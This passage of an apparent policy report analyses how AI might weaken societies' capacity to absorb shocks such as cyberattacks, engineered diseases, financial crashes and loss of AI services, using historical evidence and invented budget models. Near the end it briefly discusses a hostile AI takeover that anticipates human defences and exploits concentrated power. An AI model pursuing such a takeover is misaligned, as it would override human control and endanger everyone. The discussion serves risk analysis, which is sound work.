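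Three days earlier, the National Security Agency and two other US agencies had also found no "immediate and widespread threat", but they said AI with such abilities would inevitably spread, including to criminals and hostile states. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third group probably could too. The danger is greatest from when an attacker finds such weaknesses until the slowest hospitals and ministries have switched.

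In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already replacing its old codes and can still reject a weak replacement. He made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems that cryptography relies on.

The news did some harm by itself. A week of conflicting warnings about encryption "rattled markets", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). On 3 December, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days later, the companies confirmed that weaknesses existed. Both can be true, because a mathematical weakness does not necessarily give anyone a practical way to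 read other people's messages. But many people without technical training would have struggled to see that, and a public that trusted neither the companies nor the government might have rushed to withdraw its savings.

### Will AI help defenders more?

The essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, whose author has ties to OpenAI and Harvard, argues that AI will eventually favour cyber defence. Software is insecure partly because companies earn more from new features than from fixing old faults, and partly because a small hospital can't afford staff to install every update and watch its network all night. AI makes it cheap to fix faults, install updates and monitor networks. In the longer run, it could help programmers prove mathematically that important software does what it should. The author concedes that attackers may adopt AI sooner, so security could worsen before it improves.

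If so, cyberattacks would be most dangerous for a limited period, and the harm would depend on when that period came. Suppose AI adds two percentage points to the yearly chance of a severe attack for five years. Those years would add about 0.5 percentage points to the total risk of catastrophe if they came early, while such an attack has a 5 percent chance of becoming a catastrophe, and about 1.5 points if they came after a long erosion had raised that chance to 15 percent. A dangerous period in the late 2020s would mostly come before the slow losses of skills and newsrooms had gone far.

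The argument is weaker for small hospitals, which have to buy and set up the new tools and have put off such work before. If they do hand their security to AI agents, they will probably suffer fewer break-ins, but they will also have one more system that they can't run without AI. Better defence may therefore replace some of the risk of cyberattack with a risk from losing AI.

### Engineered diseases and war

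There is less public evidence on biological weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, a scientific review backed by some thirty governments, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The companies considered the risk serious enough to act on, but their response doesn't show how much more likely an attack has become. Biological attacks have also been too rare for anyone to calculate a rate from past cases.

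Biological attacks are much rarer than cyberattacks, partly because attackers need physical materials, equipment and a way to avoid detection as well as information. But *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* identifies biological weapons as the kind for which information may be the main obstacle, because many people could obtain the rest. The author is less sure than he is for cyberattacks whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. Because freely downloadable models keep improving, he sees restrictions on what models will answer mainly as a way to gain time to build defences, such as early detection of viruses, fast vaccines, better protective equipment, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

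Most of these defences would also help against a natural pandemic. They depend on the general response capacity that AI may be eroding, which makes biology different from computing. A company can send a software fix to millions of machines overnight without persuading anyone, but a vaccine protects people only if factories make it, nurses deliver it and the public accepts it. If AI weakens institutions and trust, it should therefore increase the harm from an engineered virus more than the harm from most cyberattacks.

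AI could make war more likely by leaving commanders less time to think. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. A system built to respond within seconds would leave no time for such a decision, although better software might also have recognised that the apparent missiles were sunlight reflecting off clouds. Nobody can defensibly estimate the rate of nuclear war, because no two nuclear powers have ever fought one.

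### Crashes that grow out of the boom

In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's chips. Both companies then look healthier, but both suffer if customers want less AI than expected. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank estimated that the largest cloud companies would sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. This would be over twice the previous year's amount and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

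The Bank worries most that these links make trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread, so that several weaknesses cause damage at once. It also considers cyberattacks a growing threat to financial stability, partly because so many firms rely on the same technologies and suppliers. In 2027 it will add advanced AI to its test of how financial firms cope with disruption, and it is preparing an exercise on simultaneous cyber incidents (Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026)). The system has held up well so far. For example, hedge funds that had to reduce their borrowing helped push up interest rates on French government debt, but the effects on other markets were limited.

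Debt of this kind is a press on finance, and the crash would be its result. The crash could happen even if AI had not damaged any newspaper or hospital. It could happen even if AI proved useful, because a useful technology can still earn less than investors expected when they paid for it.

A market crash would matter mainly because it would weaken a country's ability to handle the next shock. It is very unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity directly. The Bank of England already warns that rising public debt is reducing governments' capacity to respond, and a crash would cut their tax revenue too. It could also bankrupt a company whose AI runs hospital appointments or power grids, leaving the hospitals or grids without a system they depend on.

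Unrest belongs in the same row of the table, since inequality can lead to conflict in the way Bales describes. But unrest has so many other causes that nobody could say with confidence how much of it AI had caused.

### Losing AI: the double catastrophe

The computer failures in the previous section lasted hours or days, because the engineers who repaired them had power, food and working telephones. AI would be much harder to restore if a disaster had taken those away. The closest published model of this situation is about the climate. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes a world that has stopped warming because aircraft or other equipment spread reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. The particles fall out within about five years, so someone has to keep replacing them. Carbon dioxide continues to build up, but the particles hide its warming effect.

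If the spraying stopped, temperatures would rise by about 2°C a decade, ten times the rate of warming when Baum and colleagues wrote, until they reached the level they would have had without it. Everyone would have a strong reason to keep spraying, so in normal times it would probably continue. But a pandemic or nuclear war could make that impossible, and the survivors would then face a second catastrophe while farming by hand as fertiliser and fuel ran out. With the climate changing every few years and no scientists left to forecast it, they might not know what to plant, or might lack the right seeds.

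How large a disaster it would take to stop the programme depends on who runs it. If many countries could each do the job, neither the Second World War nor the First World War combined with the 1918 influenza would have stopped it, because the United States and others kept their industrial strength. If a single country ran it, a local disaster could stop it, but other countries could then restart the spraying or phase it out slowly. A global programme would therefore fail less often, but any failure would come when no country was left to help. Baum and colleagues can't rule out human extinction, but they also think survivors might adapt and rebuild.

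Whether the programme is worth the risk depends on how much risk spraying adds and how much it removes. In a simplified model, let c be the chance of a disaster large enough to stop the spraying, and k the chance that advanced civilisation never recovers from it. If spraying raises k from k₀ to k₁, it adds c × (k₁ − k₀) to the risk of permanent ruin. With invented values of 5 percent for c, 10 percent for k₀ and 30 percent for k₁, it adds one percentage point. Spraying then reduces the overall risk only if it lowers the risk from climate change by more than one point. Baum and colleagues add that a cooler world might be stronger when the disaster struck, and k could then fall.

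The same comparison works for AI, whose benefits might leave a country richer and better prepared before it loses the system. As with the particles, firms and governments would have strong reasons to keep AI running, so a long loss would probably need a large first shock, such as a war that destroyed data centres and power stations. The hidden harm also grows with time. Carbon dioxide builds up while the particles mask its effect, and people forget skills, retire and throw away old equipment while AI does the work. Having several independent AI suppliers would help, just as having several countries involved helps with the particles, unless the suppliers all relied on the same chips or cloud company.

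The parallel fails in one respect because stopping AI sets off no physical process like the warming that follows when spraying stops. That warming continues for decades whatever people do, whereas a society that loses AI falls back to whatever it can do without it. The loss could still be deadly if AI was running water supplies or food deliveries, but the harm needn't keep growing. AI is also easier to restore in part. People can copy a model to another country, and a small model running on a single computer could do some of the work, whereas a few aircraft can't hold back most of the warming. However, the sprayed particles stay in the air for several years, which leaves time to restart, while an AI service can stop in a second.

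A society may also choose to switch AI off. Suppose investigators find that a model used in thousands of hospitals has been giving subtly dangerous advice. Doctors would have to either keep using a system they no longer trusted or stop using it that same day. Baum and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that opponents of climate engineering take over the programme and end it, though they consider this less likely than a collapse.

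Researchers on global catastrophes use the spraying case to explain latent risk, which is risk that would cause harm only if present conditions changed. The risk exists from the day spraying begins, although nothing bad happens while spraying continues. Another example is that people have already used up most of the easily accessible coal and oil, which does little harm now but could stop survivors of a collapse from industrialising again. One could describe the same facts as a change in vulnerability over time, but the separate term draws attention to risks that do not appear in records of past accidents. For example, a hospital that depends entirely on AI can have a perfect safety record even though losing the AI would endanger its patients.

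### Attackers who wait

Attackers can choose when to strike. Suppose the chance that an attack becomes a catastrophe rises steadily from 5 to 15 percent over twenty years. An attack at a random time in that period would have, on average, a 10 percent chance of becoming a catastrophe. An attacker who waited until the end would have a 15 percent chance with the same weapons. Past attack rates would not reveal this danger, because the attacker would have done nothing while waiting.

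An attacker can also strike during another emergency. In March 2020 a cyberattack forced the University Hospital in Brno, in the Czech Republic, to postpone operations just as Covid was arriving. But criminals attack hospitals in ordinary years too, so the timing may have been a coincidence. Most criminals want victims who can pay, and gain nothing from a country's collapse. The more serious worry is that a hostile state, or a group that wants destruction for its own sake, would deliberately wait for such a moment.

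Such attackers would still have to know the country was weak. If the erosion is hard for its own government to detect, foreigners may misjudge it too. They could test the defences with small attacks, but each test would give the defenders a warning and some practice.

An attacker benefits from waiting only while the target is getting weaker. If the defenders are about to fix a weakness, an attacker who knows of it has to use it before the fix or lose the chance. The move to new cryptography creates this incentive to attack early, since any flaw in the old methods becomes far less useful once organisations have switched. Governments can't carry out the switch quietly, because thousands of organisations have to take part, and attackers can see from the public deadlines how long they have left.

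## Whether weakened societies suffer more from shocks

The third premise is that the same shock does more harm to a weakened society. An attacker who waits for a country to weaken is assuming this about an attack. An ideal test would expose a strong society and a weak one to the same hazard at the same time, as in the opening example of the two countries. COVID-19 came fairly close, because one virus reached nearly every country within a few months.

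### Trust and COVID-19

In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues compared infections and deaths in 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They first estimated how each country would have fared with average values for background conditions such as age, income, altitude and winter weather. Then they tested 28 indicators, one at a time, to see which were associated with fewer infections or with a lower death rate among infected people.

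Trust in other people stood out. If every country had had at least as much of it as Denmark, which is at about the 75th percentile, there would have been 40 percent fewer infections worldwide (uncertainty range 24 to 51 percent), assuming trust caused the difference. The figure for trust in government was 13 percent. Neither kind of trust predicted how likely an infected person was to die, perhaps because trust affects social distancing more than hospital treatment.

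The third premise is mostly about response capacity, but the measures of capacity predicted outcomes poorly. No index of pandemic preparedness predicted lower infections or death rates, and neither did government effectiveness or an index of state fragility, which covers inability to provide essential services and cope with shocks. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic rank low on preparedness and health care, yet after the adjustments they had few infections and low death rates. Taken at face value, this suggests that the weakened country in the opening example would have suffered because its people distrusted the health minister, and much less because it had lost its epidemiologists.

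Part of this result may come from differences in how countries count infections and deaths. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that better-prepared countries recorded both more fully. A country with few laboratories misses many cases and so looks successful. Bollyky and colleagues corrected for this with modelled estimates, but if they corrected too little, their results would understate the benefit of being prepared. They also point out that the indices are meant to find gaps in countries' plans, not to predict outcomes, and don't account for poor leadership, such as a government disregarding the results from its own excellent laboratories.

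Trust in other people accounted for about 17 percent of the variation in infections, and trust in government for about 7 percent. About 61 percent remained unexplained.

Even the largest of these effects is modest compared with what a global catastrophe would require. If more trust would have cut infections by 40 percent, then the lack of it raised them by about two thirds (1/0.6 is 1.67). An increase of that size would raise the death toll of the 1918 influenza from 3 to 5 percent of humanity, which is half the threshold for a global catastrophe. The earlier tables assumed that a press triples the chance of a shock becoming a catastrophe, and the COVID data do not directly support an increase that large. However, if extreme pandemics are much rarer than moderate ones, raising every death toll by two thirds could raise the chance of crossing the threshold by more than two thirds.

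### Would a country that lost trust lose more lives?

A correlation across countries doesn't establish whether weakened societies suffer more from shocks. Countries where people distrust one another also tend to have more inequality and corruption, and because Bollyky and colleagues tested each indicator separately, they couldn't tell which of these mattered. Some of the trust surveys took place as late as 2021, so a government that handled the virus well may have earned trust by doing so. Bollyky and colleagues say they did not design the study to identify causes and call for more research on differences within countries.

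In surveys during Ebola outbreaks in Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, people who trusted the government were more likely to follow its advice on distancing and vaccines. Comparing people within the same country rules out national differences as an explanation. But people who distrust officials may also be poorer than their neighbours or have had worse experiences in clinics, and either could explain why they were less likely to follow the advice.

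Changes over time are more informative. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–16, Liberia trained youth leaders, pastors and imams to visit households every day and look for the sick. In Sierra Leone, local liaison teams persuaded more people to accept vaccine trials. Bollyky and colleagues credit the recovery of public trust with curbing the epidemic. But the daily visits also found patients who would have infected others, so they would have helped even if trust had not changed.

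A better test would take regions where trust fell for a reason unrelated to health, such as a local scandal, and compare them in the next epidemic with similar regions where trust didn't fall.

These findings are also hard to apply to AI, because the kind of trust with the largest effect was the belief that most people can be trusted, while the AI studies covered earlier mostly measured trust in the news and support for politicians. These kinds of trust can change separately, since someone can stop believing what she reads online and still trust her neighbours.

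### The same state before and after its decline

Historians can also compare a state in good condition with the same state in bad condition. In *Navigating polycrisis*, Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023) collected data on more than 150 past crises to find out why similar climate shocks had such different outcomes. One of their main cases is the Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1911.

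In the first half of Qing rule, serious ecological shocks caused little turmoil, largely because state granaries got food to people who needed it. By the nineteenth century, the population had outgrown the farmland, and too many educated men competed for too few government posts. Corruption and neglect had also damaged the granaries. Shocks much like the earlier ones now came with a steep rise in unrest. A man who had repeatedly failed the civil service examinations led the Taiping rebellion of 1850–64, often called the bloodiest civil war in history.

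Of the historical cases here, this one looks most like the claim about AI. The granaries were response capacity, and their decay did most of its harm when a harvest failed. But by then Britain and other foreign powers were also putting pressure on China, and a larger population on scarce land would have been more exposed to drought even with full granaries. Hoyer and colleagues have not yet measured how strongly such internal pressures affect the outcome of a shock.

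Two of their other cases show that a state's survival or decline can be a poor measure of how its people fared. In the 1590s the Ottoman Empire faced the worst drought in its history, rebellions and foreign wars. The state survived, which Hoyer and colleagues attribute partly to its irrigation works and supply distribution systems. Yet parts of the empire lost at least half their population between the 1580s and the 1630s. The Mexican hilltop city of Monte Albán declined in the ninth century, during a period of drought and growing inequality, but many of its people seem simply to have moved. Nearby towns grew during the same period, even some in the driest parts of the valley.

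This report defines a global catastrophe mainly by deaths. By that standard, the crisis that the Ottoman state survived was far worse than the fall of Monte Albán, but any study that counts fallen states will rank Monte Albán as worse.

### Eruptions and Chinese dynasties

Weak states may attract invaders, so a study of wars can't easily separate how often shocks arrive from how much harm each one does. Volcanic eruptions avoid this problem, because no government can cause one. *Volcanic suppression of Nile summer flooding triggers revolt and constrains interstate conflict* reports that when eruptions weakened the monsoon that fed the Nile, revolts tended to follow in Ptolemaic Egypt, and its wars with the rival Seleukid Empire tended to stop. One shock can evidently make some kinds of conflict more likely and others less.

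The closest historical test of a press combined with a pulse comes from China. Gao, Ludlow and colleagues (2021), in *Volcanic climate impacts can act as ultimate and proximate causes*, compared the dates of 68 dynastic collapses over two millennia with 156 eruptions that left sulphate in polar ice. For 62 of the collapses, at least one eruption occurred between ten years before and two years after. Eruptions happened about every twelve years, so many matches would be expected by chance. But when they randomized the collapse dates 10,000 times, only about one set in 2,000 coincided with as many eruptions as the real dates did.

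Gao and colleagues then used the amount of warfare each year as a measure of existing stress. The warfare records start in 850, which left 25 collapses to analyse. Dynasties that fell after few eruptions had usually been through years of heavier fighting than those that fell after many. The correlation between volcanic sulphate and warfare over the previous eleven years was −0.41, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. They conclude that a small shock can bring down a dynasty already under stress, while a large one can do so even when there is little existing stress.

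Their explanation is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if war and eruptions never made each other worse. Suppose some dynasties fell because of war alone and others because of volcanic famine alone. Among fallen dynasties, those with little war would then have had large eruptions, because a dynasty with neither would not have fallen. The Yuan dynasty, for example, fell in 1368 after more warfare than any of the other 24 and no apparent eruption.

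To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to study all the eruptions, including those that no collapse followed, and check whether collapse was more common after eruptions in wartime. If peacetime eruptions added 5 percentage points to the chance of a collapse and wartime eruptions added 20, that would be good evidence for the third premise. No dynasty fell soon after the huge eruptions of 1257, 1600 and 1815, so even a very large shock does not always bring down a state.

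### Uncertain dates and missing survivors

The result also depends on the date chosen for each dynasty's end, and for 44 of the 68 at least one authority gives a different date. Most authorities date the end of the Ming dynasty to 1644, when rebels took Beijing and the emperor killed himself. Others prefer 1662, when the new regime executed the last serious claimant to the throne. Eruptions in 1637 and 1641 fall inside the window around 1644 but well outside the window around 1662.

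Historians also sometimes disagree about whether there was a shock. Hoyer and colleagues list the fall of the Tang dynasty in the early tenth century among severe crises with no major environmental stress. *Hydroclimatic instability accelerated the socio-political decline of the Tang Dynasty* attributes the fall partly to floods and long droughts, which did more damage because farmers had switched from hardy millet to wheat and rice. The Tang are a good example of a press and a pulse together only if the second account is right.

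Famous collapses also attract more research than places that did not collapse. Plunkett and Swindles (2022), in *Bucking the trend*, studied a remote upland site in the north of Ireland, where one would expect bad weather to drive people out. They dated the site's history using layers of volcanic ash from known eruptions, and found that people had occupied it through the climate swings of the last thousand years. They warn that most records are too coarse to connect a change in climate with a historical event, and that researchers tend to link the two anyway because they seem to coincide.

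Hoyer and colleagues avoid relying on a few famous cases, but their collection still consists of crises. It is unlikely to include, for example, a drought that a well-run state handled so smoothly that no chronicler recorded it. Omitting such cases would make a society's strength look less useful than it was.

### Do states weaken with age?

If pressures such as corruption and overpopulation build up over time, older states should be easier to topple. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 324 pre-modern states, using methods from research on human lifespans. A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. According to the website Resilience, a second database of 291 societies gave similar results. In *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023), the archaeologist Tim Kohler, who worked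 on the study, calls droughts and other disasters "just triggers that are effective, or not", depending on the society they strike.

That reading assumes that young and old states faced droughts and invasions equally often. Old, rich states may have attracted more invaders, which would have raised their risk even if they had not weakened.

The levelling off may be due to survivorship. Suppose half of all states are sturdy, with a 0.2 percent chance of ending each year, and half are fragile, with a 1 percent chance. The average risk is 0.6 percent at first. After 200 years, about 67 percent of the sturdy states remain but only 13 percent of the fragile ones, so the average has fallen to 0.33 percent even though no state has changed. Real states may therefore have kept weakening after two centuries while the fragile ones dropped out. Survivorship can't explain the initial rise, because it lowers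 the average risk.

Another gap in the data could explain some of the rise. The main database in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) includes a state only if its authority did not depend on the ruler's charisma. A kingdom that fell apart when its founder died may be missing for this reason, and leaving out such early failures makes young states look safer than they were. Kemp also left out 30 societies because their dates or their status as states were too uncertain. The dataset's dates do not distinguish a collapse from a change of rulers. An earlier study of 42 empires, which Kemp cites, found that an empire's risk of ending did not change with age.

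Even if the ageing is real, it took about two centuries. In the computer model of *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, only 30 percent of farming states end because of a surplus of would-be elites, which takes roughly that long to develop. Expanding neighbours absorb the rest. This work does not show whether ten or twenty years of erosion would be enough to matter.

### The Late Bronze Age collapse

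Around 1200 BCE, several states in the eastern Mediterranean fell within a few decades, including the Hittite Empire in what is now Turkey and the palace centres of Mycenaean Greece. Scholars have often linked these collapses to a drier, cooler period of about 300 years, but a change that slow can't explain why the Hittites fell when they did. *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc* (Manning, Kocik and colleagues, 2023) reports evidence from ancient juniper trees of a severe drought that lasted about three years.

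In *Tree Rings, Drought, and the Collapse of the Hittite Empire*, Cline (2023) argues that three years of drought would be much worse than one. People could get through single-year droughts, which were fairly common, but in a longer drought they might have to eat the seed they needed for the next harvest. Suppose a village needs 70 sacks of grain a year to eat and 20 to sow, and has 80 in store. Drought cuts the harvest to 50 sacks, 40 fewer than the village needs. The store covers two such years. In the third, the villagers eat the seed and are still hungry. If a long dry period had already shrunk the store to 40 sacks, they would reach that point in the second year.

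The Hittite case illustrates how a press and a pulse would combine if both pushed in the same direction. Letters from the time mention famine, but the tree rings can't show how much grain the Hittites had stored before the drought, so the claim that they were already weakened when it struck is a guess.

Drought was also only one of the region's troubles. Cline considers it the main driver, but he lists earthquakes, invasions, rebellions, the breakdown of international trade and possibly disease as well, and thinks the troubles multiplied one another's effects. *Earliest millet cultivation reflects steppe connections, dietary flexibility, and resilience* treats drought as one of several contributing factors in Greece, and notes that the climate changed differently from place to place. It is hard to know which of these troubles were causes and which were consequences. An invasion a few years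 after the drought, for example, could have been unrelated to it, or the drought could have left the invaders hungry too.

Hoyer and colleagues point out that Egypt and the Phoenician cities survived the same climatic shift. Better organisation may explain this, but Egypt may instead have been less exposed, because its farms depended on the Nile, whose water comes from rain far to the south. *Environmental Roots of the Late Bronze Age Crisis* describes a later burst of new activity around different centres on Cyprus, where the old pattern of settlement had disappeared by 1100 BCE. The Late Bronze Age collapse is therefore compatible with the third premise but is a weak test of it.

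### Populations that had more practice

The strongest evidence that past trouble can make people more resilient comes from prehistory. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) examines 154 population downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years. It uses the number of radiocarbon dates from each period as a rough measure of how many people were active then. Populations with more frequent downturns lost less in each one and recovered better. Frequency explained 46 percent of the variation in how well populations resisted downturns and 29 percent in how well they recovered. Farmers and herders had more downturns than most other groups, so farming may have made people more vulnerable to downturns while also giving them more practice at coping with them.

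Riris and colleagues suggest that downturns lead people to learn about their surroundings, strengthen the networks through which they share knowledge, and build. If this is right, a society that has been through several recent disasters may cope better with the next one than a society that has had a century of calm. Tropical forests also regrow faster where disturbance has been frequent, according to *Recovery and resilience of tropical forests after disturbance*, though the type of disturbance matters.

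However, the way they measured frequency may have produced part of the result. They divided each downturn's position in its region's sequence by the number of years it lasted. A region's third downturn therefore scores 60 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but only 10 if it lasted 300. This makes short downturns count as more frequent, and short downturns are probably shallower too.

They also left out studies that reported no downturns, and those populations may have been the most resilient. A population that died out could not have more downturns, so the populations with long sequences of downturns are ones that survived the earlier ones. The median downturn lasted 98 years, so a population that recovers over several generations counts as resilient here even if the people alive at the start suffered terribly.

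Some of the effect is probably still real, since people get better at most things with practice. But the effect counts against the claim about AI only if AI gives societies that practice, and AI could instead take it away. If software reroutes deliveries around every minor flood, the staff who would have to manage a major one get no practice.

### When a shock teaches and when it breaks

A warning shot is a small disaster, or just a fright, that leads people to prevent a larger one. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik. Americans had already heard about Soviet missile tests, but the satellite made them take the matter seriously. Within a year Congress had passed a law that put far more money into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled.

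Real disasters can also lead to reform. Hoyer and colleagues note that some labourers earned higher wages for a time after the plague in medieval Europe. During the unrest of the Chartist period in nineteenth-century Britain, part of the elite backed better wages and safety for industrial workers. But Hoyer and colleagues find that such outcomes are rare, and that people in power more often defend the existing system and make things worse. People can also respond to warnings in different ways. The launch of Sputnik started a space race, and a frightening AI incident could persuade one government to be careful and another to hurry.

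Some people who worry about AI argued in 2026 that warning shots may no longer work. Political groups now get such different news that an event which once would have united a country can instead lead to arguments about whether it happened. AI also improves so steadily that no single advance stands out, and it poses so many different risks that people are watching for different warnings. The first reason matters most here, because it would mean that the slow erosion (the press) disables the process by which shocks make societies stronger.

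Nobody has shown that this is happening. It is also less of a problem where specialists can act alone. Engineers can learn from a blackout, and hospitals from a cyberattack, whatever the public believes about the cause. A divided public is a bigger obstacle to measures that need votes and taxes, such as paying for hospital beds that stand empty in most years.

People can also learn the wrong lesson. Riris and colleagues mention the Norse settlers in Greenland, who relied on food from the sea to protect against crop failure. That helped in bad years but left them more vulnerable to long-term cooling of the climate.

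Whether a shock strengthens or weakens a society also depends on how long the society has to recover before the next one. Suppose a country has a response capacity of 100, and each epidemic removes 20 points by exhausting staff and emptying stockpiles. The country regains 4 points a year and, given enough time, ends up 5 points higher than before because of what it learned. It therefore grows stronger if epidemics come every ten years. If they come every three years, it regains only 12 points between them, and the fifth reduces its capacity to 48, below the level of 50 at which the pandemic in the first section would overwhelm it.

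A press can have the same effect without any increase in the number of shocks. If the country has lost so many experienced people that it regains only 1.5 points a year, it recovers 15 points in ten years and then loses 20 in the next epidemic. Epidemics used to leave it stronger, but each one now leaves it 5 points weaker.

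## What the framing changes about priorities

A country that comes out of every epidemic weaker probably has separate offices for pandemics, cyberattacks and floods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a permanent team of emergency coordinators would cut the yearly risk of catastrophe from each of these hazards by 0.02 percentage points. For the same money, each office could cut the risk from its own hazard by 0.03 points, for instance with vaccines or flood walls. All three offices would reject the team, although it would cut the total risk by 0.06 points, twice as much as any of the alternatives. This problem is common wherever budgets are divided by hazard.

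This is the main reason to think the press-pulse model should change priorities. Anyone who ranks hazards one at a time divides the benefit of general response capacity among them, and each share is too small to make that capacity a priority. People could make this mistake without AI, but it does more harm if AI is weakening something that all three offices need.

### Risk factors and layers of defence

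The philosopher Toby Ord borrowed a method from public health to count such benefits. Researchers who study the global burden of disease sort deaths by cause, such as cancer or heart attacks, but they also estimate how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. Ord applies the same method to existential risk, which he puts at about one in six over a century. He guesses that a tenth of that risk would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other. That is about 1.7 percentage points, more than he attributes to all natural hazards combined.

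Ord's numbers are personal judgements, and the method can count the same risk more than once. If a catastrophe requires both a great-power war and weak institutions, removing either one prevents it, so the method attributes all of that risk to each factor. The contributions of several risk factors can therefore add up to more than the total risk, and a government can't divide its budget in proportion to them.

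Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the defences by stage. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from ending humanity. (Their "resilience" is narrower than a country's. It is the ability of survivors somewhere to carry on and rebuild, or recovery for short.) The probability that a given hazard causes extinction is then

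p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that humanity then fails to recover.

Because p is the product of the three numbers, a policy that reduces one of them reduces p by the same proportion. Suppose c is 50 percent, g is 10 percent and e is 2 percent, so that p is 0.1 percent. Taking five percentage points off c reduces p by a tenth, but taking five off g halves it. Some layers are hardly worth funding. A large asteroid strike would almost certainly cause a global disaster whatever anyone did next, so it makes more sense to pay for deflecting asteroids and storing food.

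For most hazards, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending on all three layers, provided the budget is fairly large, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out. Their advice is meant to prevent extinction. A government that mainly wants to avoid losing a tenth of its people should put less into recovery, because recovery does nothing for people killed in the first disaster.

A risk factor weakens several layers at once. If AI raised c, g and e by a quarter each, their product p would nearly double (1.25³ is 1.95). This is a good reason to take risk factors seriously, but it doesn't show that reducing them deserves more money than reducing particular hazards. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call that an open question.

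### What press and pulse add

This work already included the idea that weakness compounds. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention slow structural changes, such as growing specialisation and global interdependence, as well as catastrophes that follow one another closely. Their example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two planes on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack on another airport had diverted so many flights there that planes could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off, and the mistake that caused the collision might have been harmless on an ordinary day.

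The press-pulse model mainly adds information about when to act, which a single value of p for the whole century does not provide. Suppose a shock has a 2 percent chance of arriving each year, and the chance that it becomes a catastrophe climbs steadily from 5 to 15 percent over twenty years. The total risk is about 3.9 percent. A repair programme that halts the climb after five years reduces the total to 2.8 percent, but the same programme reduces it only to 3.8 percent if it takes effect after fifteen years.

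A threshold would complicate this advice, because in the threshold model the same reduction in the press helps most where the press is already heavy. A government with several declining services should then help the most fragile one first, even though the ramp is a reason to protect those that still work well. But there is too little evidence for such thresholds to base plans on them, and halting a decline early helps with or without one.

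### An invented budget

Suppose a government can afford one of two programmes. The first strengthens society against three kinds of shock, each with a 1 percent chance of arriving in a given year and a 10 percent chance of then becoming a global catastrophe. Together, these shocks create a yearly catastrophe risk of about 0.30 percent. The second programme works against a sudden AI takeover, which has a yearly risk of 0.20 percent. For now, strengthening society does nothing to prevent such a takeover. The first programme would reduce vulnerability to the three shocks by 20 percent, lowering the yearly catastrophe risk by 0.06 percentage points. The second would reduce the takeover risk by 40 percent, lowering the yearly catastrophe risk by 0.08 percentage points, so it is the better choice.

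All of these inputs are invented, and fairly small changes reverse the result:

| Assumption changed | Saved by reducing vulnerability | Saved by reducing takeover risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 points | 0.08 points |
| Five kinds of shock share the weakness, not three | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Vulnerability falls by 30 percent, not 20 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Takeover risk is 0.10 percent, not 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
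| Takeover risk falls by 20 percent, not 40 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Only permanent catastrophes count | 0.003 | 0.08 |

The table assumes that the programmes cost the same. If they don't, strengthening society saves more points per dollar whenever it costs less than three quarters as much as the work on takeover. For example, if strengthening society costs 10 billion dollars and the work on takeover costs 20 billion, the first saves 0.006 points per billion and the second saves 0.004. Strengthening society would also save lives in the many shocks that never become catastrophes, a benefit the table leaves out.

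The last row makes by far the largest difference. It assumes that humanity never recovers from any takeover, or from 5 percent of the catastrophes that begin with an ordinary shock. Even eliminating vulnerability completely would then save only 0.015 points. People who care mostly about permanent outcomes therefore have a strong reason to work on takeover first, unless the condition of society affects whether a takeover succeeds.

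### Would a stronger society stop a hostile AI?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify such a takeover as an agency risk, in which someone deliberately tries to reach everybody. Such an opponent can anticipate people's survival plans and respond to them, so a remote shelter may protect its occupants from a virus but not from an AI that is looking for them.

Bales thinks the condition of society matters more at an earlier stage. A society in crisis is less likely to recognise the danger, agree that it must act, find a workable strategy and carry it out together. Concentrated power also makes an attacker's job easier, because a single strike can capture much of it. Bales cites this as one explanation of why the Spanish conquered parts of South America, where power was concentrated, more easily than North America, where it was spread out. He doubts that any extra wariness in a society AI has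 already harmed would make up for its lost capacity.

This reply works only for AI that a well-run society could stop. If half of the takeover risk in the invented budget came from such AI, reducing vulnerability by 20 percent would reduce risk by another 0.02 points, making the two programmes equally effective at 0.08 points each. Counting only permanent catastrophes, strengthening society would still reduce risk by just 0.023 points. Strengthening society helps against takeover, but it is a poor substitute for work on the AI systems themselves.

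### When erosion can justify anything

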